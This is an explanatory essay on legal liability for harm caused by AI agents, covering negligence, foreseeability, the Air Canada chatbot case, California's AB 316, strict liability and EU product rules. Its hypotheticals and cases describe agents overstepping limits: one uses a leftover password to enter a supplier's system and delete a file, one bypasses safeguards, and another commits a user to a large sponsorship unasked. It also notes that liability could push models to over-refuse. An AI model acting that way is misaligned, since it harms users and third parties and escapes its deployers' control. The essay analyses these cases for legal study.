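A fairly small lapse can be enough for a civil claim, but not for criminal negligence. Under section 2.02(2)(d) of the Model Penal Code, a person is negligent if they should be aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and their failure to notice it is a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take in their situation.

Criminal negligence differs from recklessness only in whether the person was aware of the risk. Suppose two hospital managers each let a scheduling agent run over a holiday weekend with no doctor checking its list, and a patient dies in each hospital. The first manager thought of the danger and decided to risk it. The second never thought of it, though almost anyone in that job would have. If a jury considers the lapse gross, the first manager was reckless and the second was criminally negligent.

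The leading English case is *R v Adomako* (1994), in which the House of Lords upheld an anaesthetist's conviction for manslaughter. During an eye operation, his patient's oxygen tube came loose. He failed to notice for several minutes, and the patient had a cardiac arrest and died. The prosecution did not have to prove that he knew of the danger. The jury had to decide whether he had breached a duty of care, whether the breach had caused the death, and whether it was so bad, given the risk of death, that it amounted to a crime. That last question is close to circular, since jurors are to convict if they think the conduct was criminal.

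Criminal negligence covers only some kinds of harm. Under the Code, negligence is enough for guilt only where the definition of the offence allows it, as with negligent homicide. England has no general offence of carelessly damaging someone's property. An importer who carelessly causes the loss of an order file is therefore unlikely to be guilty of a crime of negligence under either the Code or English law. There is a separate, long-running dispute over whether anyone deserves punishment for a risk they never noticed.

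### How much of the accident must be foreseeable?

People can't guard against a danger that no reasonable person would have anticipated, so American courts consider foreseeability when they decide duty, breach and proximate cause. In cases involving software agents, the parties will often disagree about how precisely the harm had to be foreseeable. In the hospital case, the developer would say, perhaps correctly, that nobody could have predicted how the agent's planning would interact with this hospital's data, and the family would say, perhaps also correctly, that anyone could have predicted that a scheduling agent might put a patient in the wrong place.

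When American juries consider breach, a fairly general description of the foreseeable danger is enough. Abungu borrows an example from Jonathan Cardi, who has studied foreseeability in all the US states. Two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox, and the other hits a parked car and kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent, because each exposed other people to the same range of dangers. The owner of the *Anna C* likewise had to foresee only that someone in a busy harbour might handle the barges carelessly, not that a tanker's propeller would be involved.

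To decide proximate cause, courts look more closely at what happened. A claim can fail if the type of harm was unforeseeable or the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events.

Judges disagree most about duty. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard dislodged a passenger's parcel. It contained fireworks, which exploded and injured Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some distance away. Judge Cardozo held that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could have foreseen a danger to her. Judge Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes a general duty of care and that the jury should consider foreseeability when deciding proximate cause. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin have since stopped considering foreseeability when deciding duty, but courts in most states still do. In some states, including New York, judges examine the facts of a case so closely when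 deciding duty that a claim may fail before a jury hears it.

Abungu wants to change the law on duty in those states so that judges treat an injury as foreseeable to the developer if an autonomous agent causes it through misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended). The hospital case would then reach a jury, and the developer could still argue that it had been careful or that the death was too remote. Other states, such as Iowa, presume that a duty exists but let judges set it aside for policy reasons. Abungu would allow that only in extraordinary cases, such as when national security is at stake.

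The justification is that developers made these systems unpredictable. Abungu takes the idea of an "abstraction choice" from Andrew Selbst, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Elizabeth Kumar. An engineer who designs a coffee machine specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, and ignores where the beans come from. AI developers also choose what to ignore. They could use simple decision trees or written rules that people can follow, but they prefer huge neural networks because these perform better. Instead of programming each step, they may use reinforcement learning, specifying a reward and letting the system find its own way to earn it. Abungu thinks it would be unfair to let developers escape liability on the grounds of unpredictability that they engineered.

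Developers might reply that opacity is inherent in complex learning systems, that they spend a lot of money trying to understand their models, or that the whole industry builds AI this way. Abungu answers that more thoughtful design could reduce the opacity and that companies still put performance first. The appeal to industry practice is the weakest reply, because American courts have long held that an entire industry's custom can be careless.

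Abungu is less convincing about the alternatives. A simple decision tree can't plan a holiday or chase a debt, so for many agents the developer's choice was whether to build the agent at all. Proof that a developer chose an opaque design doesn't prove that the choice was unreasonable, but it does weaken the excuse that nobody could have foreseen the harm. In *Vaughan v. Menlove*, Tindal imagined a chemist who leaves together ingredients that are harmless separately but can ignite when combined, and had no doubt that the chemist would be liable for a fire. A developer who releases an agent knowing that its behaviour is hard to predict is in a similar position.

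One objection is that any accident is foreseeable if the harm is described broadly enough. "Someone might get hurt" covers every accident, so a foreseeability requirement met by that description would be useless. Abungu answers that the change would apply only to duty, and only to personal injury claims against AI developers. That is true, but the family and the developer would still disagree before the jury about how broadly to describe the harm.

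A better way to choose the level of detail is to look at the precaution the defendant left out. A doctor checking the surgical list each morning would have caught a misplaced heart patient, whatever had caused the error. It therefore doesn't matter whether anyone could have foreseen the cause, and P in Hand's formula should include every route to that kind of mistake. The developer would have a much better defence if the agent had instead harmed the patient by changing a prescription in a system that nobody could have known it could reach, because checking the surgical list would not have caught that change.

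Yao (2026) points out in *Acting with AI* that a generous view of foreseeability may establish a duty of care, but not how to divide the fault when a user, a developer and others all contributed to the harm.

### What careful developers and deployers do

Herbosch thinks that existing negligence law can deal with AI fairly well, because only the category of harm has to be foreseeable. For a narrow system, the category is obvious. A tool that reads medical scans may misread one, and a self-driving car may crash. Herbosch accepts that this could change as systems become more autonomous. The argument is already less persuasive for a general-purpose agent with a browser, a mailbox and a payment card, which can cause many of the harms that a person at a keyboard can.

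Developers' two main duties on this account are to make reliable software and to tell users how to use it reliably. Reliability is difficult to reduce to one number because some errors do more harm than others. If a tool wrongly flags a healthy scan, the patient has some unnecessary tests, but if it misses a tumour, the patient may die. The developer should therefore usually try harder to avoid missed tumours than false alarms, although a tool that flagged every scan would be useless.

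At some point, further testing and training is no longer worth the expense. As the technology improves, a tool that is only slightly better than human doctors may not meet the standard of reasonable care. But offering a tool that is worse than its competitors is not necessarily negligent, because it may be cheaper or easier to obtain. Herbosch also expects developers to warn people about errors, allow for human supervision where mistakes would be serious, and keep accurate performance logs.

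A deployer's duty depends on its relationship with the victim. A doctor owes a patient the same standard of care with or without AI. Herbosch mainly asks whether the deployer could reasonably rely on this system for this task. Using it to double-check a doctor's own reading of a scan is rarely a problem. If the deployer relied on the system completely, it matters how closely anyone supervised it and whether they could understand the reasons for its outputs. Checking every output may take so much work that the system is no longer useful. The court would then ask whether it was reasonable to adopt the system, and to keep using it once the deployer had seen how it behaved.

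Ryan Abbott, a law professor, suggested a different comparison in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018). A court would ask whether a reasonable person in the machine's place would have done what it did. If a manufacturer could prove that its machine was generally safer than a reasonable person, the manufacturer would be liable only if the machine's act failed that test. As machines improved, courts could compare them with a "reasonable computer" instead, and the manufacturer would still pay.

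This would make the hospital case much simpler, because the family would only have to show that no competent scheduler would have moved the patient, rather than find a mistake in the agent's design or training. But machines and people make different mistakes. A system that prevents a hundred deaths may cause one in a way that no human would, and that would be negligence under Abbott's test even if the developer could have done nothing more at a reasonable cost.

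Yao objects to any standard that requires courts to judge whether an AI system's outputs were reasonable, because most judges and jurors lack the expertise in machine learning to do so. The objection is stronger against the "reasonable computer" than against the comparison with a person, which jurors make all the time.

Despite its name, Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard is a test of the product's design. Under it, the developer should make the agent ask for confirmation before any high-risk action, show how uncertain its advice is, check during long tasks that it is still pursuing the user's goals, and keep records that nobody can secretly alter. Yao gives the example of Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs,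 about $31,000. He said he could not pay, and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

A judge doesn't need to know anything about neural networks to find out whether an agent had to ask before committing its user to a payment of that size, so Yao's standard is easier to apply than Abbott's. But a developer could satisfy it on paper by having the agent ask for confirmation so often that users approve everything without reading it. Yao also accepts that users who knowingly switch an agent to an autonomous mode may share the blame, though this would not excuse a developer who set no limits on what the agent could do.

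### Proving breach in an opaque system

Abungu describes an argument by Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland that victims will often lose because they can't reconstruct how the AI system reached its decision, and so can't prove breach or causation. The argument seems too pessimistic about breach. The patient's family could use internal emails and test records to show that nobody had tried the agent on emergency cases, without having to explain what happened inside the model. The practical difficulty is that the developer holds most of this evidence.

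Causation is much easier to prove if the missing precaution was outside the model, such as a spending limit or a person who approved changes to the list, than if it was better training or testing. Claimants therefore have good reason to concentrate on precautions outside the model.

Courts sometimes help a claimant who lacks evidence because of the defendant. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), which Abungu cites, a father and son drowned in a hotel pool with no lifeguard, and nobody saw how it happened. California's Supreme Court required the hotel to prove that its failure to provide a lifeguard had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. Yao would let courts treat missing or incomplete agent logs similarly. This seems fair where the defendant controlled the logging and could have kept records cheaply.

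### Air Canada's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, applied negligence law to a chatbot. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died in November 2022, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket. The answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36 in total and applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused.

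The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, a form of negligence that covers careless statements and allows compensation for purely financial loss. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found that the airline owed its customer, Moffatt, a duty of care, that the chatbot's answer was misleading, and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and would not otherwise have flown at the last minute. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

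Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers said this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another.

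Hedley (2024) called the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a post to a mailing list for legal scholars. The reasoning on breach is thin. The airline gave the tribunal no information about the kind of chatbot it used, and the decision does not discuss testing. Rivers inferred carelessness mainly from the wrong answer and from the airline's failure to explain why customers should have to check it. If courts routinely did that, companies would be liable for almost every chatbot error, which is close to strict liability. The case is more useful as an example of how little a company gains by denying responsibility for its chatbot.

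### What California stops defendants from arguing

California has since banned that sort of argument. AB 316, a 2025 law that took effect on 1 January 2026, added *Civil Code section 1714.46*. The section applies to civil cases in which an AI system allegedly harmed the claimant, and it bars defendants who developed, modified or used the system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

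*AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the state Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, cited Air Canada as a company that had tried this defence, but reported no examples of anyone succeeding with it. The legislature was therefore acting before the defence was known to have worked. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, said they understood the aim but feared that courts would exclude any evidence about what the AI had done, even where relevant to causation, foreseeability or someone else's fault.

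The Senate changed the bill in September 2025 to clarify that a defendant can still raise any other defence and offer evidence about causation, foreseeability or comparative fault. Comparative fault means that other people or companies share the blame. A jury may then divide responsibility, as one did between a driver and Tesla in *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025). Baker Botts, a law firm, describes the ban as "narrow but targeted". The committee stressed that claimants must still prove every element of their case.

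In the hospital case, a Californian developer could no longer deny liability on the ground that the agent had moved the patient on its own. It could still argue that it had tested the agent properly, that no reasonable developer would have foreseen this error, or that the hospital had switched off a safety check. The boundary between permitted and banned defences may be hard to draw. If a developer argues that the agent's bizarre decision broke the chain of causation, a court could treat that as permitted evidence about causation or as a reworded version of the banned defence. The law also leaves foreseeability open, so it does not settle the dispute Abungu is trying to resolve.

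### The importer's precautions

The importer and the supplier already do business together, which makes a duty of care more plausible than it would be between strangers. The difficulty for the supplier is how the court will classify the loss. If the court treats the deleted order file as damaged property, the claim is fairly ordinary. If it treats the $40,000 as purely financial loss, it may find that the importer owed no duty, and the supplier would have to rely on their contract.

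Whether the importer breached its duty of care depends largely on the cost of the precaution. Suppose checking each of the agent's steps would take $5 of the importer's time per task, and a reasonable business would have put the chance of a $40,000 loss at one in 10,000. The expected loss is $4, less than the cost of checking, so the importer does not have to check every step. But suppose the agent also has a setting that makes it ask for approval only before it uses a password or deletes something. Because it would never ask on most tasks, the setting would cost only a few cents per task. The importer should then have turned it on, provided a reasonable business would have known about both the setting and the danger.

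The developer's general warning that agents sometimes exceed their instructions was probably too vague to make the importer reckless. In a negligence claim, however, the warning helps to show what a reasonable business would have known, and not having read it would not help the importer.

The earlier break-in at a customer's system makes the supplier's case much stronger. The chance of another intrusion is now about one in ten. If one intrusion in 20 destroys something worth $40,000, the expected loss is $200 per task, so even the $5 check is clearly worth making. The importer can't defend itself by showing that it honestly forgot the incident.

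The supplier must also prove that the precaution would have saved the file. If the agent had asked for permission to delete it, a reasonably careful importer would have refused, so factual cause should not be hard to prove. Proximate cause is more arguable. The importer may say that the earlier incident warned it only about an agent looking around in someone else's system, and that deletion is a different kind of harm. The supplier will describe the danger as interference with other people's data. The supplier has the better argument, since anyone who lets an intruder into a computer system should expect that it might damage something.

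The importer could point out that the supplier had left an old password working and kept no copy of the file. If a court put a quarter of the blame on the supplier, the damages would fall to $30,000. The supplier might also sue the developer for selling an agent that used any password it found without asking for permission. A safer default setting would have protected every customer, so the developer might have had to provide it even if no single customer faced much risk.

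Suppose, though, that there had been no earlier incident, the developer had tested the agent thoroughly, and the importer had turned on every sensible safeguard. Suppose also that the agent bypassed those safeguards in a way that neither the developer nor the importer could reasonably have prevented. Neither was negligent, so the supplier bears the $40,000 loss itself unless it was insured or has a claim under its contract.

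## Strict liability in civil law, and the case for extending it to AI

Under a strict liability rule, the importer or the developer might have to pay for the supplier's $40,000 loss even if both had been careful. The claimant must still prove a fact that triggers the rule, such as that the defendant kept a tiger or sold a defective product. The claimant must also prove that the tiger or the defect caused the damage, and that the rule covers damage of that kind. For example, someone who falls ill near a chemical store may not have to prove that its owner was careless, but must prove that the chemicals caused the illness. The defendant can usually argue that the claimant was partly to blame. Strict liability crimes raise separate objections because they lead to punishment.

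### Escapes and dangerous activities

In the 1860s John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir. They found disused mine shafts under the site and did not seal them properly. When the reservoir filled, water burst through the shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands had not been careless and knew nothing about the shafts, but in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868) the House of Lords made him pay for the damage. The rule was that people who bring onto their land something likely to do harm if it escapes are liable for that harm even if they took care, at least if this is a "non-natural" use of the land.

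English judges have since narrowed the rule. In *Read v Lyons* (1947), a shell exploded inside a munitions factory and injured an inspector, who lost her claim because nothing had escaped from the site. In *Transco v Stockport* (2003), the House of Lords limited the rule to exceptionally dangerous and unusual uses of land that damage someone else's land. The rule therefore doesn't help the supplier, because the agent didn't physically escape from the importer's premises and the damage was to an order file rather than to land.

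American courts have a broader rule for "abnormally dangerous" activities. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of a blaster whose dynamite showers a passer-by with rubble and a neighbour whose pet tiger bites off someone's hand. Both must pay even if they took reasonable precautions. Many judges identify such activities using the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law. It lists six factors: how likely harm is, how serious it would be, whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits the place, and whether its value to the community outweighs the danger.

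The Third Restatement has only two requirements: the activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that common use was once one factor among several and now rules out strict liability.

At the 2026 We Robot conference, Veronica Paternolli and Ryan Calo asked whether AI is more like a train or a hot air balloon. According to netwars' *The railway and the balloon* (2026), American law made nineteenth-century balloonists strictly liable because nobody could control where a balloon came down. Railways were far more disruptive but more predictable, so they were liable only for negligence. Software agents are hard to predict, like balloons, but they are becoming as common as trains. Under the Third Restatement, strict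 liability could stop applying to a risky kind of agent simply because many firms used it, even if it had become no safer.

The importer would probably not be strictly liable under either Restatement. Using an agent to chase a debt doesn't create a high risk of physical harm, and an approval setting would remove much of the danger. Developers that train the most powerful models are more plausible defendants, and most of the academic dispute is about them.

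### Animals and employees

Under England's Animals Act 1971, the keeper of a tiger or another dangerous species is strictly liable for the damage it does. The keeper of a dog or a horse is strictly liable only in narrower circumstances, and only if the keeper knew about the characteristic that made the animal dangerous. American common law is similar.

After the earlier break-in, the importer is in a similar position to the owner of a dog that has already bitten someone. If courts treated agents like dogs, the importer would be liable for the next break-in however many safeguards it had turned on, whereas in a negligence claim those safeguards would be a good defence. But the animal rules apply only to animals, and the analogy is imperfect because the developer may have replaced the model behind the agent since the first incident, whereas the dog is still the same dog. What the importer learned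 about the old model may not help it predict how the new one will behave.

The rules about employees fit better. Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's wrong if it is closely connected with the job, however carefully the employer chose and supervised that employee. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), an auditor at Morrisons posted the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues online. The UK Supreme Court held that Morrisons was not vicariously liable, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta against the supermarket and not its business.

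Suppose the importer had given the refund task to a clerk, who found the old password, logged in and deleted the file. The clerk would have been trying to recover the importer's money, so the importer would probably be vicariously liable for any civil wrong the clerk committed. If a software agent does the same thing, the importer is not vicariously liable for the agent's actions, because the agent is not a legal person and cannot commit a civil wrong. The importer can therefore reduce its legal exposure by replacing a clerk with software, even if the software is no safer.

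This is a good argument for extending strict liability to businesses that use AI agents, and some scholars would do so by treating an AI system as an employee. Ramakrishnan objects that these proposals often look like negligence rules but impose strict liability, because even a careful person would have to pay for the machine's "negligence". That is true, but employers already accept the same arrangement for their human staff. The harder problem is deciding what counts as a wrong by a machine, which leads back to the dispute over Abbott's "reasonable computer".

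### Defective products

A manufacturer can be strictly liable for harm that a defective product causes. American lawyers distinguish defects in manufacturing, design and warnings, and only liability for manufacturing defects is clearly strict. If a cracked bottle leaves the factory and injures someone, the company is liable even if its inspections were excellent. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand. Justice Traynor of California's Supreme Court argued in a separate opinion that the bottler should be liable without proof of negligence, partly because an injured person can't be familiar with the manufacturing process. California's courts adopted strict product liability in the 1960s, and most other states followed.

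Software rarely has this kind of defect, because copies are normally identical. Claimants usually argue that the whole design was unsafe or that the developer should have warned people. For design defects, the Third Restatement of 1998 moved to a "risk-utility" test, which Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* describes as more like negligence than strict liability. The claimant normally has to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk.

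Suppose the developer could have made the agent ask for approval before deleting anything. This would have cost 5 cents per task and prevented an average of $1 of harm per task. The design is defective because the safer version would have prevented more harm than it cost. Under the Hand formula, a careful developer would have chosen the safer version for the same reason. Warning claims are similar, since they depend on which risks the developer could have foreseen and what warning would have been reasonable.

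Strict liability for defective designs does differ from negligence in places. Retailers can be liable for a defective design they had no part in. In California, once the claimant proves that the design caused the harm, the manufacturer has to prove that its benefits outweigh its risks. Some courts also ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, which is a stricter test. But Ramakrishnan notes that in many of those cases the accident is so strange that a jury could infer negligence from it anyway.

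"Design" is also an awkward word for an AI model, because developers set the numbers inside it through automated training rather than choosing them one by one. If the developer's mistake was skipping a safety test or employing too few people to watch for misuse, a question about alternative designs may distract the jury from what went wrong. Product liability also normally requires a sale or commercial distribution, so it doesn't cover a model that a company uses only internally or that a thief steals.

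### Whether software is a product

Courts traditionally did not treat information and services as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia to pick wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software which fails to work as designed might be one.

Most American states have not settled whether software is a product. In 2023 a California state judge held that social media platforms were not products but let negligence claims against them continue. A month later a federal judge there decided that some of the platforms' design features could be products. In 2025 a Missouri appeals court held that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product.

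In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Florida refused to dismiss most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*, and his mother sued the chatbot's developer, its founders and Google. Judge Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations.

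The ruling also allowed the mother to pursue Google as the maker of a component. Rinkerman (2026), in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, stresses that a judge at this stage decides only whether the allegations would support a claim if true. Conway refused the defendants permission for an early appeal in July 2025. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle *Garcia* and four related cases, so no jury considered the alleged defects and no higher court reviewed the ruling, which other judges may follow but don't have to.

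Even if courts accept that the importer's agent is a product, the supplier might not recover damages. Product liability mainly covers personal injury and property damage, and a court could treat the lost order file as purely financial loss. The claim would also most naturally be against the developer, because the importer didn't make or sell the agent.

### The new European rules

The European Union has settled the question by legislation. Directive 2024/2853, which replaces a directive from 1985, expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It excludes free and open-source software that the developer supplies non-commercially. The new rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write the directive into national law. A directive doesn't by itself create duties between private parties. In a country that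 misses the deadline, an injured person would have to rely on existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can, or seek compensation from the state.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people may reasonably expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after release. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but several presumptions make this easier.

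Suppose a family tells a software agent to tidy a laptop and it erases ten years of photographs. A court must presume that the agent was defective if the family shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the loss, if the developer refuses to disclose evidence as the court ordered, or if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage. Once the family has established a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage if damage of that kind is typical of it.

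If the technology is so complex that proving the defect or the causal link is still excessively difficult after the developer has disclosed its evidence, the court also presumes the defect or link once the family shows that it is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. In most cases it can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove that defence. The defence matters for AI because developers often can't explain a model's behaviour even after studying it. But a developer's own failure to find the defect is not enough, because the defence depends on what anyone could have discovered.

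The supplier would get nothing under the directive. Only human beings can claim, not companies, and the directive doesn't cover the loss of data used for professional purposes. The importer also wouldn't be liable under it, because the importer uses the agent but doesn't make it or bring it into the European market.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused a system's output. In February 2025 the Commission said it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Claims against businesses that merely use AI therefore still depend mostly on each country's own law of fault.

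### The argument from activity levels

Supporters of strict liability for AI want it to cover more than defective products. Their economic argument has four premises:

1. Some AI systems will harm people even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.
2. Under negligence law, developers and users do not pay for this remaining harm, so they have no financial reason to consider it when they decide how much to use a system.
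3. Judges and juries can't correct this, because they ask how carefully someone did something and rarely whether the person should have done it at all, or less often.
4. Developers and users can limit the use of a system, improve it, or buy insurance and include the cost in their prices, while victims can usually do little.

The conclusion is that developers or users should pay for the harm whether or not they were careful. The economist Steven Shavell is the best-known source of the point about activity level, the economists' term for how much people do something. Ramakrishnan illustrates it with a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because the scenery is nicer. The extra miles endanger pedestrians, but few judges would let a jury find the driver negligent for choosing them. Under strict liability, the driver would have to weigh the view against the expected cost of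 an accident.

Suppose a firm uses an AI agent to collect small debts. With no precautions, each task causes an average of $100 of harm to other people. Spending $10 per task on approval checks reduces this to $60, and no other precaution is worth its cost. The firm earns $50 per task after paying for the checks.

| Rule and decision | Firm | Other people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence: the firm makes the checks and runs the task | +$50 | −$60 | −$10 |
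| Strict liability: the firm makes the checks and runs the task | −$10 | $0 | −$10 |
| Strict liability: the firm stops | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Under a negligence rule, the firm can continue the task and keep its $50 because it was careful, but under strict liability it would lose an average of $10 each time and so would stop. Both rules encourage the firm to make the checks, which cost $10 and prevent $40 of harm. Strict liability would still allow the task if customers valued the service enough to pay $20 more, since the firm would then earn $70 and pay an average of $60 in compensation.

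But the Hand formula seems to give the same answer as strict liability. Not running the task costs the firm $50 and prevents $60 of harm, so stopping is itself a precaution worth taking. The argument therefore works only if courts don't treat stopping as a precaution. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of Weil's work, asserts that under current American law they don't.

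Ramakrishnan disagrees, and cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. In the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), Lord Reid similarly said that if people can't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play there at all. A developer that releases a model knowing it may do serious harm could hardly defend itself by saying it couldn't make the model safer.

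Ramakrishnan has the better argument about large decisions, such as whether to release a dangerous model, but the activity-level argument is more persuasive about small, repeated ones. A court could consider whether a developer should have released a debt-collecting agent, but it is unlikely to ask whether the firm should have used it 800 times instead of 1,000.

A separate objection is that many activities benefit people who don't pay for them. Suppose each debt-collecting task also gives other people $30 of benefit, perhaps because prompt payment keeps small suppliers in business. The total benefit is then $80, which is more than the $60 of harm, but under strict liability the firm still loses $10 and stops. Shavell answers that the government should subsidise such benefits. A subsidy of $30 per task would make the firm carry on.

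The subsidy would have to depend on the task, though, because a general grant to the developer wouldn't change its incentives about particular uses. Ramakrishnan's example is a model that answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone misuses an answer, it has a reason to make the model refuse too often, however large its grant. No government is likely to set a separate subsidy for each kind of answer. This is a serious problem for strict liability that covers everything a general-purpose model does, but a much smaller one for a single-purpose agent whose customers pay for most of its benefits.

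### Harms too large to pay for

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) is mainly about disasters for which no company could pay, including human extinction, after which there would be nobody to sue. A company with $5 billion can't lose more than $5 billion, so the threat of damages gives it no more reason to avoid an accident that would cost $5 trillion than one that would cost $5 billion.

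Weil proposes that courts treat the training and deployment of advanced, unpredictable AI systems as abnormally dangerous. Courts would also award punitive damages, on top of compensation, in smaller cases where the company can still pay. Claimants normally have to prove malice or recklessness to get punitive damages, and Weil would drop that requirement.

As a simplified example, suppose a flaw in a model has a 1-in-100 chance of causing an accident that costs $1 million, and a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $10 million. If only the small accident can lead to a successful lawsuit, the court would have to add $1 billion in punitive damages to account for the catastrophe risk, since a 1-in-100 chance of paying $1 billion also has an expected cost of $10 million.

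Nobody has reliable figures for such probabilities. The award would also be 1,000 times the compensation, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Weil thinks legislation is a more likely route than the courts. A statute would give companies fair warning, but it could not remove a constitutional limit.

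The proposal also depends on small accidents happening first. In comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that it would work badly if key decision-makers expected few warning incidents. Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil would therefore award punitive damages only to the extent that the best ways of preventing the small accident would also reduce the larger risk. Weil would have legislators require insurance that increases with a system's dangerous capabilities, so a company would have to persuade an insurer before training or deploying the system.

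Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability gives companies worse incentives than negligence when they might go bankrupt, because careful companies are still liable for the harm they cause. In one example, a developer has $5 billion, its model might cause $200 billion of harm, and it can choose between three safety programmes. The table adds the cost of each programme to the developer's own expected loss under strict liability.

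| Programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected loss | Developer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic programme, although the comprehensive one would reduce the expected harm to others from $2 billion to $200 million. Under negligence, it would choose the advanced programme if it were confident a jury would accept this as reasonable care, because it would then pay $50 million and owe no damages.

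But the Hand formula requires the comprehensive programme, which costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents a further $800 million of expected harm. If juries required it too, it would be cheaper for the developer to buy the basic programme and risk bankruptcy, at a total expected cost of $60 million. Negligence therefore improves on strict liability here only if juries demand less than the formula requires. Neither rule is a good substitute for safety regulation when the possible harm far exceeds the company's assets, and Ramakrishnan also concludes that such regulation is urgently needed.

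### The case for keeping several rules

Henderson's *Rethinking Robot Liability* (Boston College Law Review, 2026) rejects blanket strict liability for AI harms because AI activities differ too much for one rule. An AI-enabled treadmill, for example, is much less dangerous than an AI demolition robot. Henderson expects negligence and product liability to deal with most cases, because courts have long adapted them to new technology. Legislators would write targeted statutes for potentially catastrophic activities, and insurance would compensate most victims of accidents that were nobody's legal fault.

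Henderson also argues that no theory of tort law justifies one system for AI and another for everything else. If a human driver and a self-driving car cause identical accidents without carelessness, it is hard to explain why only the self-driving car's victim should recover damages. This is a good objection to strict liability for everything that uses AI, but Weil's proposal is narrower. Courts already treat dynamite differently from hammers because it is more dangerous, and they could treat some models differently from others for the same reason.

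It is difficult to decide which models strict liability should cover. Ramakrishnan compares a model that can attack critical infrastructure by itself with models that can only find weaknesses in computer code. These models differ in risk, so a court would have to weigh dangers against benefits, much as it does in a negligence case. Strict liability for misuse could also go too far. If a beginner learns to program from a model and later uses those skills to rob a cryptocurrency wallet, few people would think the developer should be liable just because the model taught him well.

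Strict liability would still spare victims from having to prove that better testing would have prevented the injury. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement in negligence cases. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and an accident of that kind happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it.

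Ramakrishnan would also let a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction alone, such as a model encouraging a user's suicide. That would give many victims most of the practical benefit of strict liability, but it would not help those whose developer could prove it had been careful.

Several scholars would choose the liability rule according to the type of harm. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, supports no-fault compensation for physical injuries from AI, modelled on workers' compensation, because manufacturers and deployers can reduce these risks and insure against them. Logue would not extend it to investment advice, because a market crash hits all customers at once and no insurer could cover the losses. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, likewise favour different rules for different uses of AI.

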